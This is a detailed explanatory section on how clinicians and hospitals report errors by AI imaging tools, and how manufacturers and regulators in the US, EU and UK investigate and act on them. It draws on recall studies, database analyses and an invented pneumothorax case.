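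### Reporting inside the hospital and to the vendor

| Channel | Who can use it | What it accepts | How fast it works | Does the developer see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject button | Anyone reading with the tool | A click, sometimes with a comment | Immediately | Depends on the product and the contract |
| Department's AI lead | All staff | Any error or doubt | Same day, if the lead can switch off the tool | Only if the lead passes it on |
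| Hospital incident system | All staff | Harm and near misses | Depends on hospital policy | Only if the hospital passes it on |
| Vendor's complaint line | Any customer, usually through the AI lead | Any suspected fault | Depends on the contract | Yes, if the vendor is also the developer; otherwise ask |

A click on "reject" records that the reader disagreed with the tool, but not why. The flag may have been false, or it may have pointed to a pneumothorax the clinical team already knew about. When the tool misses a finding, there may be no button to click. Buttons are useful for counting disagreements, but a serious error needs a written report as well.

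Hospital incident forms may have no category for AI, so including the product's name and the letters "AI" in the description makes the report easier to find later. Practices need to find these reports to follow the American College of Radiology's recommendation that they periodically review adverse events potentially related to AI in their existing peer-learning meetings.

Telling the vendor about an error can create legal duties for the manufacturer, even if the radiologist never contacts a regulator. The FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* defines a complaint as any written, electronic or oral communication that alleges a deficiency in, for example, a device's reliability, safety or performance. The manufacturer has to assess whether the complaint describes an event that it must report. A remark to a salesperson could therefore count, but an email with "complaint" in the subject line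 is harder to lose or to mistake for a support request. The hospital should ask for a complaint number. If another company developed the tool, the hospital should also ask for confirmation that the legal manufacturer, the company named on the label, has received the complaint.

### Legal deadlines in the United States and the EU

| Place | Event | Who must report it, and to whom | Deadline after becoming aware |
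|---|---|---|---|
| US | Death | Hospital, to the FDA and the manufacturer | 10 working days |
| US | Serious injury | Hospital, to the manufacturer (to the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown) | 10 working days |
| US | Death, serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause either if it happened again | Manufacturer, to the FDA | 30 calendar days, or 5 working days in some urgent cases |
| EU | Serious incident | Manufacturer, to the national authority | 15 days |
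| EU | Death or unanticipated serious deterioration in health | Manufacturer, to the national authority | 10 days |
| EU | Serious threat to public health | Manufacturer, to the national authority | 2 days |

The US reporting duties for hospitals also apply to nursing homes and outpatient diagnostic centres, but not to physicians' offices. Each facility covered must also send the FDA a summary of its death and serious injury reports by 1 January each year.

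A US hospital must report when a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, without waiting for proof. An injury counts as serious if it is life-threatening, causes permanent damage or needs treatment to prevent permanent damage. The FDA includes events that result from user error, poor design or poor labelling, so the hospital must report a death even if the radiologist should have overruled the tool. The hospital has ten days to report from when its medical staff learn of the event, so a radiologist who waits a week before telling the risk office has used up much of that time.

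Hospitals don't have to report a malfunction that hurt nobody. Any clinician can still report one through MedWatch, the FDA's voluntary reporting programme, using Form 3500 online or by fax. The clinician should also tell the manufacturer, which may itself have to report it.

In March 2026, the FDA announced that its new database, AEMS, would publish reports in real time and replace MAUDE, the existing device database, in May. The agency's reporting page still describes MAUDE, so anyone looking for similar reports may need to search both.

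### The UK's Yellow Card scheme

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) runs the UK's Yellow Card scheme. Anyone can use it to report a problem with a medical device, including AI software, according to the MHRA's *Yellow Card reporting site*. Manufacturers have a legal duty to report incidents. The MHRA describes reporting by hospitals as essential but not legally required.

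The MHRA encourages hospitals to apply the same three criteria as manufacturers:

1. An event has occurred, which can include a test result or other information showing that something could go wrong.
2. Somebody suspects that the device contributed.
3. The event led, or might have led, to death or a serious deterioration in someone's health.

The third criterion covers near misses. Imaging software seldom injures anyone directly, so the MHRA's *Guidance for manufacturers on reporting adverse incidents involving software* focuses on indirect harm, such as a delayed diagnosis or unnecessary treatment. Its examples include an AI tool meant to identify normal X-rays that misses an abnormality, and a triage tool that misses signs of an acute stroke. Under the guidance, manufacturers should also supply relevant hardware and operating-system version numbers, which a hospital may have to look up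 for them.

The British Society of Interventional Radiology (BSIR) tells its members to report as soon as possible with whatever details they have, and to use the fastest means available for serious cases. It also asks them to copy in the hospital's device safety officer. The MHRA sends the report to the manufacturer but still advises hospitals to notify the developer themselves.

The Yellow Card website serves England and Wales. NHS staff in Scotland report to Health Facilities Scotland instead, while device reporting in Northern Ireland falls under EU rules.

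### Reporting in the European Union

*Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017) requires EU member states to encourage and enable clinicians to report suspected serious incidents to the national authority for medical devices. The authority must make sure the manufacturer hears about the incident without delay. The manufacturer must then file its own report or explain why it thinks the incident wasn't serious. The regulation sets no deadline for clinicians, but national law may be stricter.

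The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Questions and Answers on vigilance terms and concepts* (2023) explains that a "serious incident" includes events that could have caused serious harm but didn't. A manufacturer that isn't sure whether an incident is reportable must report it, and may send an incomplete report first to meet the deadline.

A European Commission proposal from December 2025 would extend the 15-day deadline to 30 days for less severe incidents, according to A&O Shearman's *Medical devices EU Commission proposes MDR and IVDR revision*. In July 2026, *Medical Devices*, a page from Croatia's regulator HALMED, still gave the deadline as 15 days.

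The AI Act has a separate incident-reporting rule for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes it as a duty on providers that also makes users accountable to some extent. The high-risk duties don't apply to most AI medical devices until August 2028. For medical devices, the Act as adopted in 2024 requires these extra reports only for breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, such as anti-discrimination laws, so a missed pneumothorax would normally still fall under device law.

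### ECRI's Problem Reporting Network

ECRI (2026) announced on 25 August that it had widened its Problem Reporting Network to cover AI errors explicitly. The free, confidential network has collected reports of medical device problems since 1972. US clinicians and health-care organisations can report errors and malfunctions, even those caught before they reached a patient.

The network accepts reports about AI tools generally as well as AI-enabled devices, so it may be a suitable place to report errors made by a report-drafting model that the FDA hasn't authorised. A hospital using such a model under a research protocol also needs to tell the study's lead investigator about the error.

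ECRI's clinical and engineering staff investigate each report and tell the sender what they found, but the announcement gives no time limit for a reply. If they identify a safety risk, ECRI informs manufacturers, hospitals and regulators through a hazard report. Reporting to ECRI doesn't fulfil a hospital's legal duties, and ECRI encourages hospitals to use the required channels as well.

### Assess-AI and what a registry can miss

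A registry collects results continuously, so it doesn't depend on somebody noticing an error. Assess-AI, which the American College of Radiology launched in 2024, compares each tool's outputs with the radiologists' reports and shows how often they agree. According to the college's *Assess-AI FAQs*, hospitals submit the AI results, report text, patient demographics and examination details. The only protected health information the registry requires is the examination date. Software helps remove the rest, but the hospital remains responsible for checking that it has been removed.

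The registry uses a language model to read the reports, asking it, for example, whether the radiologist reported a brain haemorrhage. The college calls the model's answer a "surrogate ground truth" because no radiologist has checked it. As with a vendor's dashboard, comparing the imaging tool's output with the radiologist's report can miss errors that both share.

The registry therefore does not replace reporting individual errors. It can show that a tool disagrees with radiologists more often at one hospital than at others, and the hospital can then investigate those cases. As of spring 2026, the registry covered uses such as pneumothorax, pulmonary embolism, misplaced tubes and breast density, according to the American College of Radiology's *First Practice Parameter for Imaging AI* (2026). The listed uses did not include detecting breast cancer or lung nodules.

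Fees range from $1,500 for a group with up to five radiologists and five imaging locations to $12,500 for the largest groups. Hospitals new to the college's registries pay another $500. The national comparison may still include few hospitals. *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI*, an undated Radiology Business article, reported that four health systems were fully live and dozens more were joining.

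In a news bulletin at the time of the launch, *ACR Offers Strategies to Address MRI Biopsy Needle Shortage*, the college said that developers would also be able to obtain performance reports based on local practices. These reports could reveal a pattern, but a developer trying to explain one missed pneumothorax still needs the images and details from the hospital.

### Choosing a route for four kinds of case

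| Case | Example | Inside the hospital | Outside the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | A missed pneumothorax delays treatment, and the patient gets worse | File an incident report and call the AI lead the same day | Tell the manufacturer. In the US, the risk office checks the ten-day duty; in the UK, use the Yellow Card scheme; in the EU, report to the national authority |
| Near miss | A triage tool misses a brain haemorrhage, but a radiologist happens to open the scan early | The same as for harm | Tell the manufacturer, and report to the regulator if a repeat could cause serious harm. US hospitals can also use ECRI |
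| Repeated harmless error | The tool keeps flagging skin folds, and radiologists dismiss the flags | The AI lead counts the cases and collects examples | Send the vendor one report covering them all |
| Misleading heatmap, correct output | The tool correctly flags a left pneumothorax, but the heat is on the right | Save the screen and check the overlay on other images | Tell the vendor; treat it as a near miss if someone could have acted on the wrong side |

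When a patient is harmed, the hospital should report the event before it knows the cause. The FDA states that submitting a report isn't evidence that the device caused the event. The AI lead also has to decide that day whether other patients are at risk and whether to switch off the tool.

A clinician can report a near miss even if the vendor objects that it was to be expected, since a tool with a sensitivity of 90% misses one affected patient in ten. The vendor's point about overall accuracy is fair, but a single miss can't show whether sensitivity is still 90%. The MHRA's examples of what to report include missed findings, with no requirement to show first that the tool misses too many. The manufacturer can then compare the event with others reported to it.

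Repeated harmless errors would take too long to report one by one. In the earlier example, with 99 false flags a month, ten-minute reports would take more than 16 hours. A single report with ten typical images and a monthly count takes far less time and is more useful to the developer. The BSIR warns that apparently minor incidents may become more significant when combined with similar ones. UK manufacturers must also tell the MHRA about a significant rise in incidents, even when the individual events aren't normally reportable. The AI lead should report again if the number rises or if a radiologist acts on one of the false flags.

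A misleading heatmap is the easiest of the four errors to leave unrecorded, because the flag was correct, so the reject count doesn't change and a registry records agreement. The department should first check whether the software has flipped the overlay on other images, because a display fault could affect every patient. If only this map looks wrong, the department should save it with the other odd maps it has kept. Display problems can be reportable in themselves. The MHRA's guidance gives the example of a user missing a warning because the designers didn't allow for colour blindness, which could easily happen with a red and green heatmap.

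### Why clinicians under-report

Many errors probably reach none of these channels. The FDA receives more than two million device reports a year but lists under-reporting as a limitation of its reporting system. Less is known about how often clinicians report errors by imaging AI, because most of the available evidence concerns other tools or health care in general.

ECRI published a survey of 124 people alongside its August announcement. About 38 (31%) said they had encountered an AI output they believed was incorrect or misleading over the past year, while 34% had not and 35% were unsure. About 11 (9%) reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care.

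If everyone in the "unsure" group had encountered a wrong output, the total would be 66% instead of 31%. People can't report an error they don't recognise, and in imaging, the correct diagnosis may emerge only weeks later in another department.

But the survey is weak evidence about radiologists. Most respondents were leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance, who may hear about errors only when somebody reports them. The tools they encountered most often were AI scribes, which write up consultations, followed by decision support in health records and chatbots. The survey recorded unverified beliefs, and the published results don't show how many respondents reported the errors they encountered. The results also can't show how often AI tools are wrong, because they count people instead of outputs.

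Some clinicians may notice an error but not regard it as an incident. Commenting on Pulse's 2025 article *MHRA asks GPs to report all AI inaccuracies to Yellow Card scheme*, a GP who didn't use AI scribes wrote that he wouldn't report himself for a mistake he had corrected in his own first draft, and asked why AI should be different. A radiologist could say the same about an AI-drafted report. One difference is that the same model may be making that mistake in hundreds of hospitals, where not everyone will catch it.

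The MHRA told Pulse that it had found no incident reports related to AI scribes in its Yellow Card database. The tools have probably made mistakes, since the Royal College of GPs already knew that they can produce inaccurate or made-up details. These mistakes may have gone unreported because some scribes don't count as medical devices, or because clinicians corrected most of the errors before they had any effect.

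Fear of blame probably also discourages clinicians from reporting AI errors. ECRI's *AI Use in Diagnostic Care, Rural Care Access* lists both a failure to recognise and report harm and a culture of blame among its ten main patient-safety concerns for 2026. ECRI's chief medical officer, Dheerendra Kommala, says in 24x7's *AI in Diagnosis, Rural Care Gaps, Preventable Diseases Lead* that early warning signs can be overlooked when clinicians don't feel safe reporting concerns. An AI error can be particularly awkward to report because a radiologist who followed a wrong flag has to admit it, and the "before and after" line in the error report makes that admission explicit. Radiologists are more likely to fill in that line honestly if the department uses it to examine the tool and the workflow, and keeps it out of performance reviews.

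## What developers and regulators do with reports

Suppose the hospital sends the manufacturer its report on case 41, the left pneumothorax that the tool scored 0.41 and didn't flag. The manufacturer has to decide whether to tell a regulator. It also has to find out why the score was low and check whether other hospitals have the same problem. Both the case and the investigation below are invented.

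### Sorting the complaint

US quality rules require a manufacturer to review every complaint and, if it decides not to investigate one, to record why. Staff give the complaint a number, check that they have the image and the software version, and search for similar complaints.

Case 41 is urgent because the patient needed a chest drain, so the manufacturer would probably report it to the FDA as a serious injury within 30 days. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) explain in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* that a shorter, five-day deadline generally applies only when the manufacturer has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. The investigation may take longer than either deadline, but the manufacturer can file what it knows and add the cause later.

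### Reproducing the error

The developer first runs the original image through version 3.2. If the score is 0.41 again, the hospital's copy of the tool probably worked as designed. If it is 0.70, something changed the image before it reached the tool. For example, the hospital's network may have sent a compressed copy.

Suppose the score is 0.41 again. The hospital also asked what version 3.1 would have scored on the three pneumothoraces missed since the update, so the developer runs both versions on those cases.

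| Image | Version 3.1 | Version 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Case 41 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Second miss | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| Third miss | 0.55 | 0.38 |

With the threshold at 0.50, version 3.1 would have flagged all three images. But the hospital picked them because version 3.2 had missed them, and version 3.2 may catch others that version 3.1 missed. The developer therefore tests both versions on 200 portable radiographs with a pneumothorax confirmed by CT. Version 3.1 flags 170 and version 3.2 flags 150. These totals include 25 radiographs that only version 3.1 flags and five that only version 3.2 flags. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen less than once in a thousand such tests.

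The developer also has to compare false flags, because the update may have reduced them.

### Finding the cause

| Possible cause | What the developer does | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Image quality | Scores other radiographs of the same patient | The tool flags a sharp image but not a blurred or rotated one |
| Integration | Compares the file the tool received with the one in the PACS | The two files get different scores |
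| Threshold | Plots the scores of confirmed cases from the hospital | The tool ranks patients well, but many real cases fall just below 0.50 |
| Labelling | Asks experts to reread similar training images | Many small pneumothoraces have the label "absent" |
| Model | Runs the old and new versions on the same files | The new version gives lower scores |

More than one of these may apply. For example, the developer might have trained version 3.2 on an extra 50,000 portable radiographs, using labels taken from reports that often left out small pneumothoraces. The model would have changed, but the underlying fault would be in the labels.

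Human error can also cause a reported problem. Babic and colleagues describe a 2019 report about HeartFlow, a product that estimates blood flow in the heart's arteries from a CT scan. A patient received a negative result, later developed serious chest pain, and needed urgent cardiac catheterisation. The company found that an analyst's mistake, not a software failure, had caused the false negative. Babic and colleagues consider it inaccurate to classify the event as an injury, because the device didn't cause it. However, US reporting rules also cover user error.

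### Choosing a response

| Response | In case 41 | New FDA authorisation needed first? |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to users | Warn hospitals that version 3.2 misses more pneumothoraces on portable radiographs | Usually not |
| Return to the old version | Reinstall version 3.1 | Usually not, if the FDA had cleared it |
| New threshold | Lower it from 0.50 to 0.40 for portable radiographs | Often, unless a change control plan covers it |
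| Retraining | Correct the labels and train the model again | Often, unless a change control plan covers it |

Advice is the quickest response, but it works only if people read it. Regulators also issue advice. The FDA once wrote to clinicians about software that detects blocked arteries in the brain, warning that using it outside its intended purpose could lead to misdiagnosis, injury or death.

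Lowering the threshold to 0.40 would catch two of the three missed pneumothoraces. If it also reduced specificity from 95% to 90%, a hospital with 990 unaffected patients a month would get about 50 more false flags. Retraining would correct the fault itself but could take months, so the safest immediate step is probably to reinstall version 3.1.

Any of these responses can be accompanied by a recall or a field safety notice, which is the manufacturer's letter to customers about a corrective action. In the United States, a recall doesn't always mean that hospitals have to stop using the product. *Is post-market surveillance of AI devices working?*, an analysis by the regulatory consultancy Hardian Health, explains that the term covers corrections as well as removals. A recall of AI software may therefore reach a hospital as an ordinary update with a letter attached. The FDA puts recalls in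 three classes, from Class I (a reasonable chance of serious harm or death) to Class III (harm unlikely).

### Changes that need new authorisation

The manufacturer of a device cleared through the 510(k) route needs a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and for any major change to the intended use. The manufacturer first decides whether a change meets these criteria and records the decision, but the FDA may later disagree. Fixing a bug so that the software again matches its cleared specification usually needs no new clearance. Retraining a model to catch smaller pneumothoraces may well need one, and extending an adult tool to children almost certainly does.

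A predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews along with the device, can spare the manufacturer some of these submissions. A plan for the pneumothorax tool might look like this:

| Part of the plan | Example |
|---|---|
| Planned changes | Retrain the model on images from more types of scanner; move the threshold within the range 0.40 to 0.60 |
| Method | Where new images come from, who labels them, which unseen patients the developer tests on, and what result a new version must achieve |
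| Effect on patients | How each change could cause harm, such as more false flags, and how the tests would reveal it |

The manufacturer can release a new version without another submission if it passes the planned tests. The plan doesn't cover a version that fails them, or one that adds rib fractures to the tool's list of findings. Most AI devices cleared in 2025 had no such plan, so their manufacturers still have to judge each change separately.

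A plan's value depends on the quality of its test. If version 3.2 was released under this plan, the test images may have been mostly of standing patients, which would have hidden the loss of performance on portable radiographs. Using the same test patients for every update also weakens the test over time, because the developer gradually chooses versions that do well on those patients. If the developer trains on the hospital's three images, it has to leave them out of the test.

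In the EU, the manufacturer of a typical AI imaging tool must tell its notified body about substantial changes before making them, and the notified body decides whether they need further assessment. The AI Act also lets providers of systems that continue to learn describe some changes in advance, so that those changes don't count as substantial modifications later.

### Cases in which feedback changed a product

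In one documented imaging case, data from the Grampian screening service twice led the vendor to reset a mammography tool's threshold. But this feedback came from researchers with tens of thousands of examinations, and the changes were local. The case doesn't show that one radiologist's complaint would have had the same effect.

Complaints from clinicians have led to changes in simpler devices. *A Machine Learning Algorithm to Predict Medical Device Recall* describes doctors who reported repeated safety problems with pigtail catheters and large vascular access devices to the manufacturers and the FDA. As far as they know, the FDA only acknowledged the reports in writing, while the manufacturers adopted some of their suggestions. This is one group's experience, but it supports sending a report to the manufacturer even when a regulator has already received one.

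### Why feedback can mislead a developer

Even thousands of accepted and rejected flags can give a developer an unreliable test set or unreliable training labels, because radiologists sometimes accept false flags and overlook findings that the tool missed. Suppose a tool with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity reads 10,000 radiographs, 100 of which show a pneumothorax. It correctly flags 80 of these, misses 20, and falsely flags 495 other radiographs. Radiologists, who see the output before they report, accept all 80 correct flags and 45 of the false ones. They find eight of the 20 missed pneumothoraces and overlook 12.

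| | Truth | According to the feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 80 | 125 |
| Missed pneumothoraces | 20 | 8 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 94% |
| False flags | 495 | 450 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 14% | 22% |

The feedback makes the tool look better than it is on every measure, and the error grows if radiologists don't report everything they find. If they reported only two of the eight misses to the developer, the apparent sensitivity would be 98%.

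Retraining on this feedback could make the tool worse. The developer would label 133 images "pneumothorax present", but 45 of them show no pneumothorax. It would also label 12 images "absent" that do show one. The model would learn to repeat its own errors and those that radiologists made because automation bias led them to follow it.

Misses that the tool and the radiologist share are the hardest to find, even in research. In *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, two radiologists and three AI tools assessed 3,902 head CTs for bleeding. All five called 3,517 of the scans negative, and the researchers sent only the other 385 for final review. That review confirmed 176 bleeds, including eight that both radiologists had missed but at least one tool had caught. If one in 200 of the unreviewed scans also contained a bleed, about 18 more bleeds went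 uncounted. A developer who relies on users' reports has even less information, because only one radiologist and one tool assess each scan.

Corrections can also misrepresent which errors are common. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers corrected 29 of 46 false AI marks on benign macrocalcifications (63%), 81 of 177 on benign microcalcifications (46%) and only nine of 42 on benign masses (21%). Masses accounted for 16% of these false marks but 8% of the corrections. These shares are approximate because the paper's table gives lower totals for each type. Benign masses may also be hard to dismiss without AI, but a developer who studied only the corrections would still underestimate how often the AI falsely marks them.

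A few keen users can have a similar effect. Suppose five hospitals each encounter 100 errors. An energetic AI lead at one hospital reports 60, and the other hospitals report five each. Three-quarters of the developer's reports then come from a hospital with a fifth of the errors. If that hospital takes mostly portable radiographs, the developer may improve the tool for portable radiographs and neglect the rest.

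A tool with more reports than another can still have a lower reporting rate if it is used more often. For example, 40 reports from 400,000 examinations is a rate of 1 per 10,000, while 10 reports from 20,000 examinations is a rate of 5 per 10,000. Manufacturers can usually get the number of examinations from the tool's logs, if the contract allows it. The rate also depends on how willing people are to report, so a high rate may reflect a hospital that is careful about reporting problems.

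### Getting better feedback

The developer can correct much of this by choosing cases for review instead of waiting for complaints. In the example above, the tool didn't flag 9,425 radiographs. Suppose 400 of them scored between 0.30 and 0.50, and 12 of the 20 missed pneumothoraces were among those 400. Experts could read all 400, plus a random 1,000 of the remaining 9,025, without seeing the tool's output or the original report.

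The experts should find the 12 misses and, on average, about one of the other eight. Each miss found in the random sample represents about nine, so the estimate would be 12 + 9 = 21 misses, and a sensitivity of 79%. This estimate depends heavily on chance. It would be 87% if the random sample contained no misses, and 73% if it contained two. All three estimates are closer to the true 80% than the 94% from the feedback. The experts also need to read a sample of the accepted flags, or the 45 false ones will still be counted as correct.

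Reading 1,400 radiographs is a lot of work for one hospital but less for a developer with a hundred customers. Taking a fixed number from each hospital also stops the most active one from dominating the sample. Where possible, the developer should use labels from CT, surgery or later records, provided the tool's flag didn't prompt the test.

### What reports in the FDA's database show

MAUDE, the FDA's database of device reports, contains few reports about AI imaging tools. Babic and colleagues matched 823 AI devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Two products outside imaging, one that identifies microorganisms and one that measures blood glucose, accounted for 594 of the reports (63%). HeartFlow's category had 101, and radiology triage software had two.

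Of the 943 reports, 857 described malfunctions, 84 injuries and two deaths. The malfunctions included misidentified microorganisms, wrong glucose readings and false negatives. Some resulted from user error, such as one man's use of expired test strips. Neither death report gives good reason to suspect the device. In one case the family said the death was unrelated, and in the other the report mentioned many health problems but gave no sign that the device was involved. Babic and colleagues also cite an earlier analysis of reports from 2015 to 2021, which found that user errors and the way people applied the devices were particularly likely to cause harm.

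Many reports lack the details that an investigator would need. None of the 943 reports gave the location of the event, and 32% gave no date, compared with 22% of reports about medical devices in general. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) reviewed 429 reports about AI-enabled devices. Of these, 148 (34%) contained too little information to tell whether the problem was related to AI, and another 108 (25%) described a problem that was potentially related to it.

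The consultancy Hardian Health looked for reports on stand-alone AI software and found none for ten product categories covering 244 devices, including 83 triage tools. Babic and colleagues found two reports on triage tools, which suggests that Hardian Health's search missed some. The consultancy also sells regulatory services, so it benefits if manufacturers worry about surveillance. Even so, two reports are very few for tools that hospitals use every day and that inevitably miss some disease. Hardian Health thinks that users and manufacturers aren't reporting problems, which is more likely than the tools causing no reportable problems.

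Diligent reporting can make a company look worse. Hardian Health says that the Swedish maker of RayStation, a radiotherapy planning program, itself reported small issues more than 90 times and resolved them without a recall. A buyer who compared RayStation with a product that had no reports might wrongly conclude that RayStation was worse.

Individual reports are poorly suited to catching faults such as poor calibration, which shows up only across many patients. Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers should update the FDA every three months on substantial changes to training data or conditions of use, and should check performance in different groups of patients. That would help only if manufacturers collected reliable data from hospitals and took the same precautions against biased feedback.

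### What recalls show

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) reports that 60 of 950 AI devices had 182 recall events between them. Of these recalls, 43% came within a year of clearance, about twice the share for all 510(k) devices.

That figure describes recall events, not devices. The researchers counted each pairing of a recall number and a device as one event, so a single fault could produce several. Only about 3% of the devices had a first recall within a year. The comparison with older devices may also exaggerate the difference. The FDA had cleared many of the AI devices only recently, so later recalls hadn't had time to happen, which pushes up the share of early ones.

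Manufacturers attributed 109 of the 182 recall events to diagnostic or measurement errors and 44 to a delay or loss of function. These categories don't show whether the AI was at fault. The count excludes software updates that weren't labelled as recalls, so it may miss some fixes to faulty models.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted fewer recalled devices. They used a different list of devices and an earlier cut-off date, which may explain part of the difference.

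| | Lee and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Devices studied | 950 | 903 |
| Devices with a recall | 60 (6.3%) | 43 (4.8%) |
| Data up to | November 2024 | August 2024 |
| Time to recall | 43% of events within a year | Median of 458 days |

Ren and colleagues found that manufacturers had recalled 29 of 239 devices that combined software with hardware (12.1%), but only 14 of 664 software-only devices (2.1%). Most tools that flag findings on images are software only. The lower recall rate may mean that software-only devices have fewer faults, or that their faults are harder to notice than a broken scanner.

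Both studies found more recalls among devices that lacked clinical evidence. Ren and colleagues found that manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. Other differences between the devices could explain some of this gap, but the finding is another reason to ask a vendor for published studies.

Ren and colleagues also searched 18 European countries' regulatory websites and found 179 field safety notices about 39 of the devices. Twenty-two of the 43 recalled devices had no matching notice or MAUDE report. The search may have missed some notices or reports, but a clinician who finds no complaints about a product can't conclude that it has never been recalled.

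They report that problems with how people used a device most often triggered recalls, but their analysis shows only that devices with such problems were more likely to be recalled, not that the problems were the reason.

### The TruDi navigation system

TruDi is a surgical navigation system that shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. It had been on sale for about three years when its seller, Acclarent, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning to the system. Reuters reported in February 2026 that the FDA had received eight reports about TruDi before that change, seven of malfunctions and one of an injury, and at least 100 afterwards.

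According to the later reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of these reports alleged that the system had misinformed surgeons about the position of their instruments. One patient reportedly leaked cerebrospinal fluid from the nose, and a surgeon reportedly punctured the base of another patient's skull. Two other patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery. Both filed lawsuits in Texas claiming that the AI had contributed to their injuries. Acclarent has denied the allegations, which Reuters couldn't independently verify.

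Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when the events took place. It said there was "no credible evidence to show any causal connection" between the system, its AI and any injury.

Integra is right that these reports can't establish cause. Reports rose from eight in about three years to 100 in about four, or roughly nine times as many per year. But if surgeons used TruDi nine times as often after 2021, the rate per operation didn't change, and Reuters doesn't give the number of operations. Publicity or lawsuits may have prompted people to report events they would once have ignored, and other parts of the system may have changed at the same time as the AI. A surgeon can also injure an artery when the navigation is accurate.

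But the reports don't rule out the AI as a cause either. A ninefold increase in reports after a software change is a good reason to investigate, especially when many of them describe the same kind of error. Investigators would need the number of operations before and after the change, and recordings of the system's data that they could replay with the AI function on and off.

The FDA may struggle to do this for every product. Five current and former agency scientists told Reuters the agency was having trouble keeping pace with new AI devices after losing key staff, while a government spokesperson said it was trying to increase capacity. Reuters also found reports about dozens of other AI devices. In one, someone complained that Sonio Detect, a prenatal ultrasound program, labelled fetal structures wrongly and matched them to the wrong body parts. An imaging department could test a complaint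 like that more easily than one about a surgical device, by running the stored images again and asking a specialist who hadn't seen the labels to name each structure.
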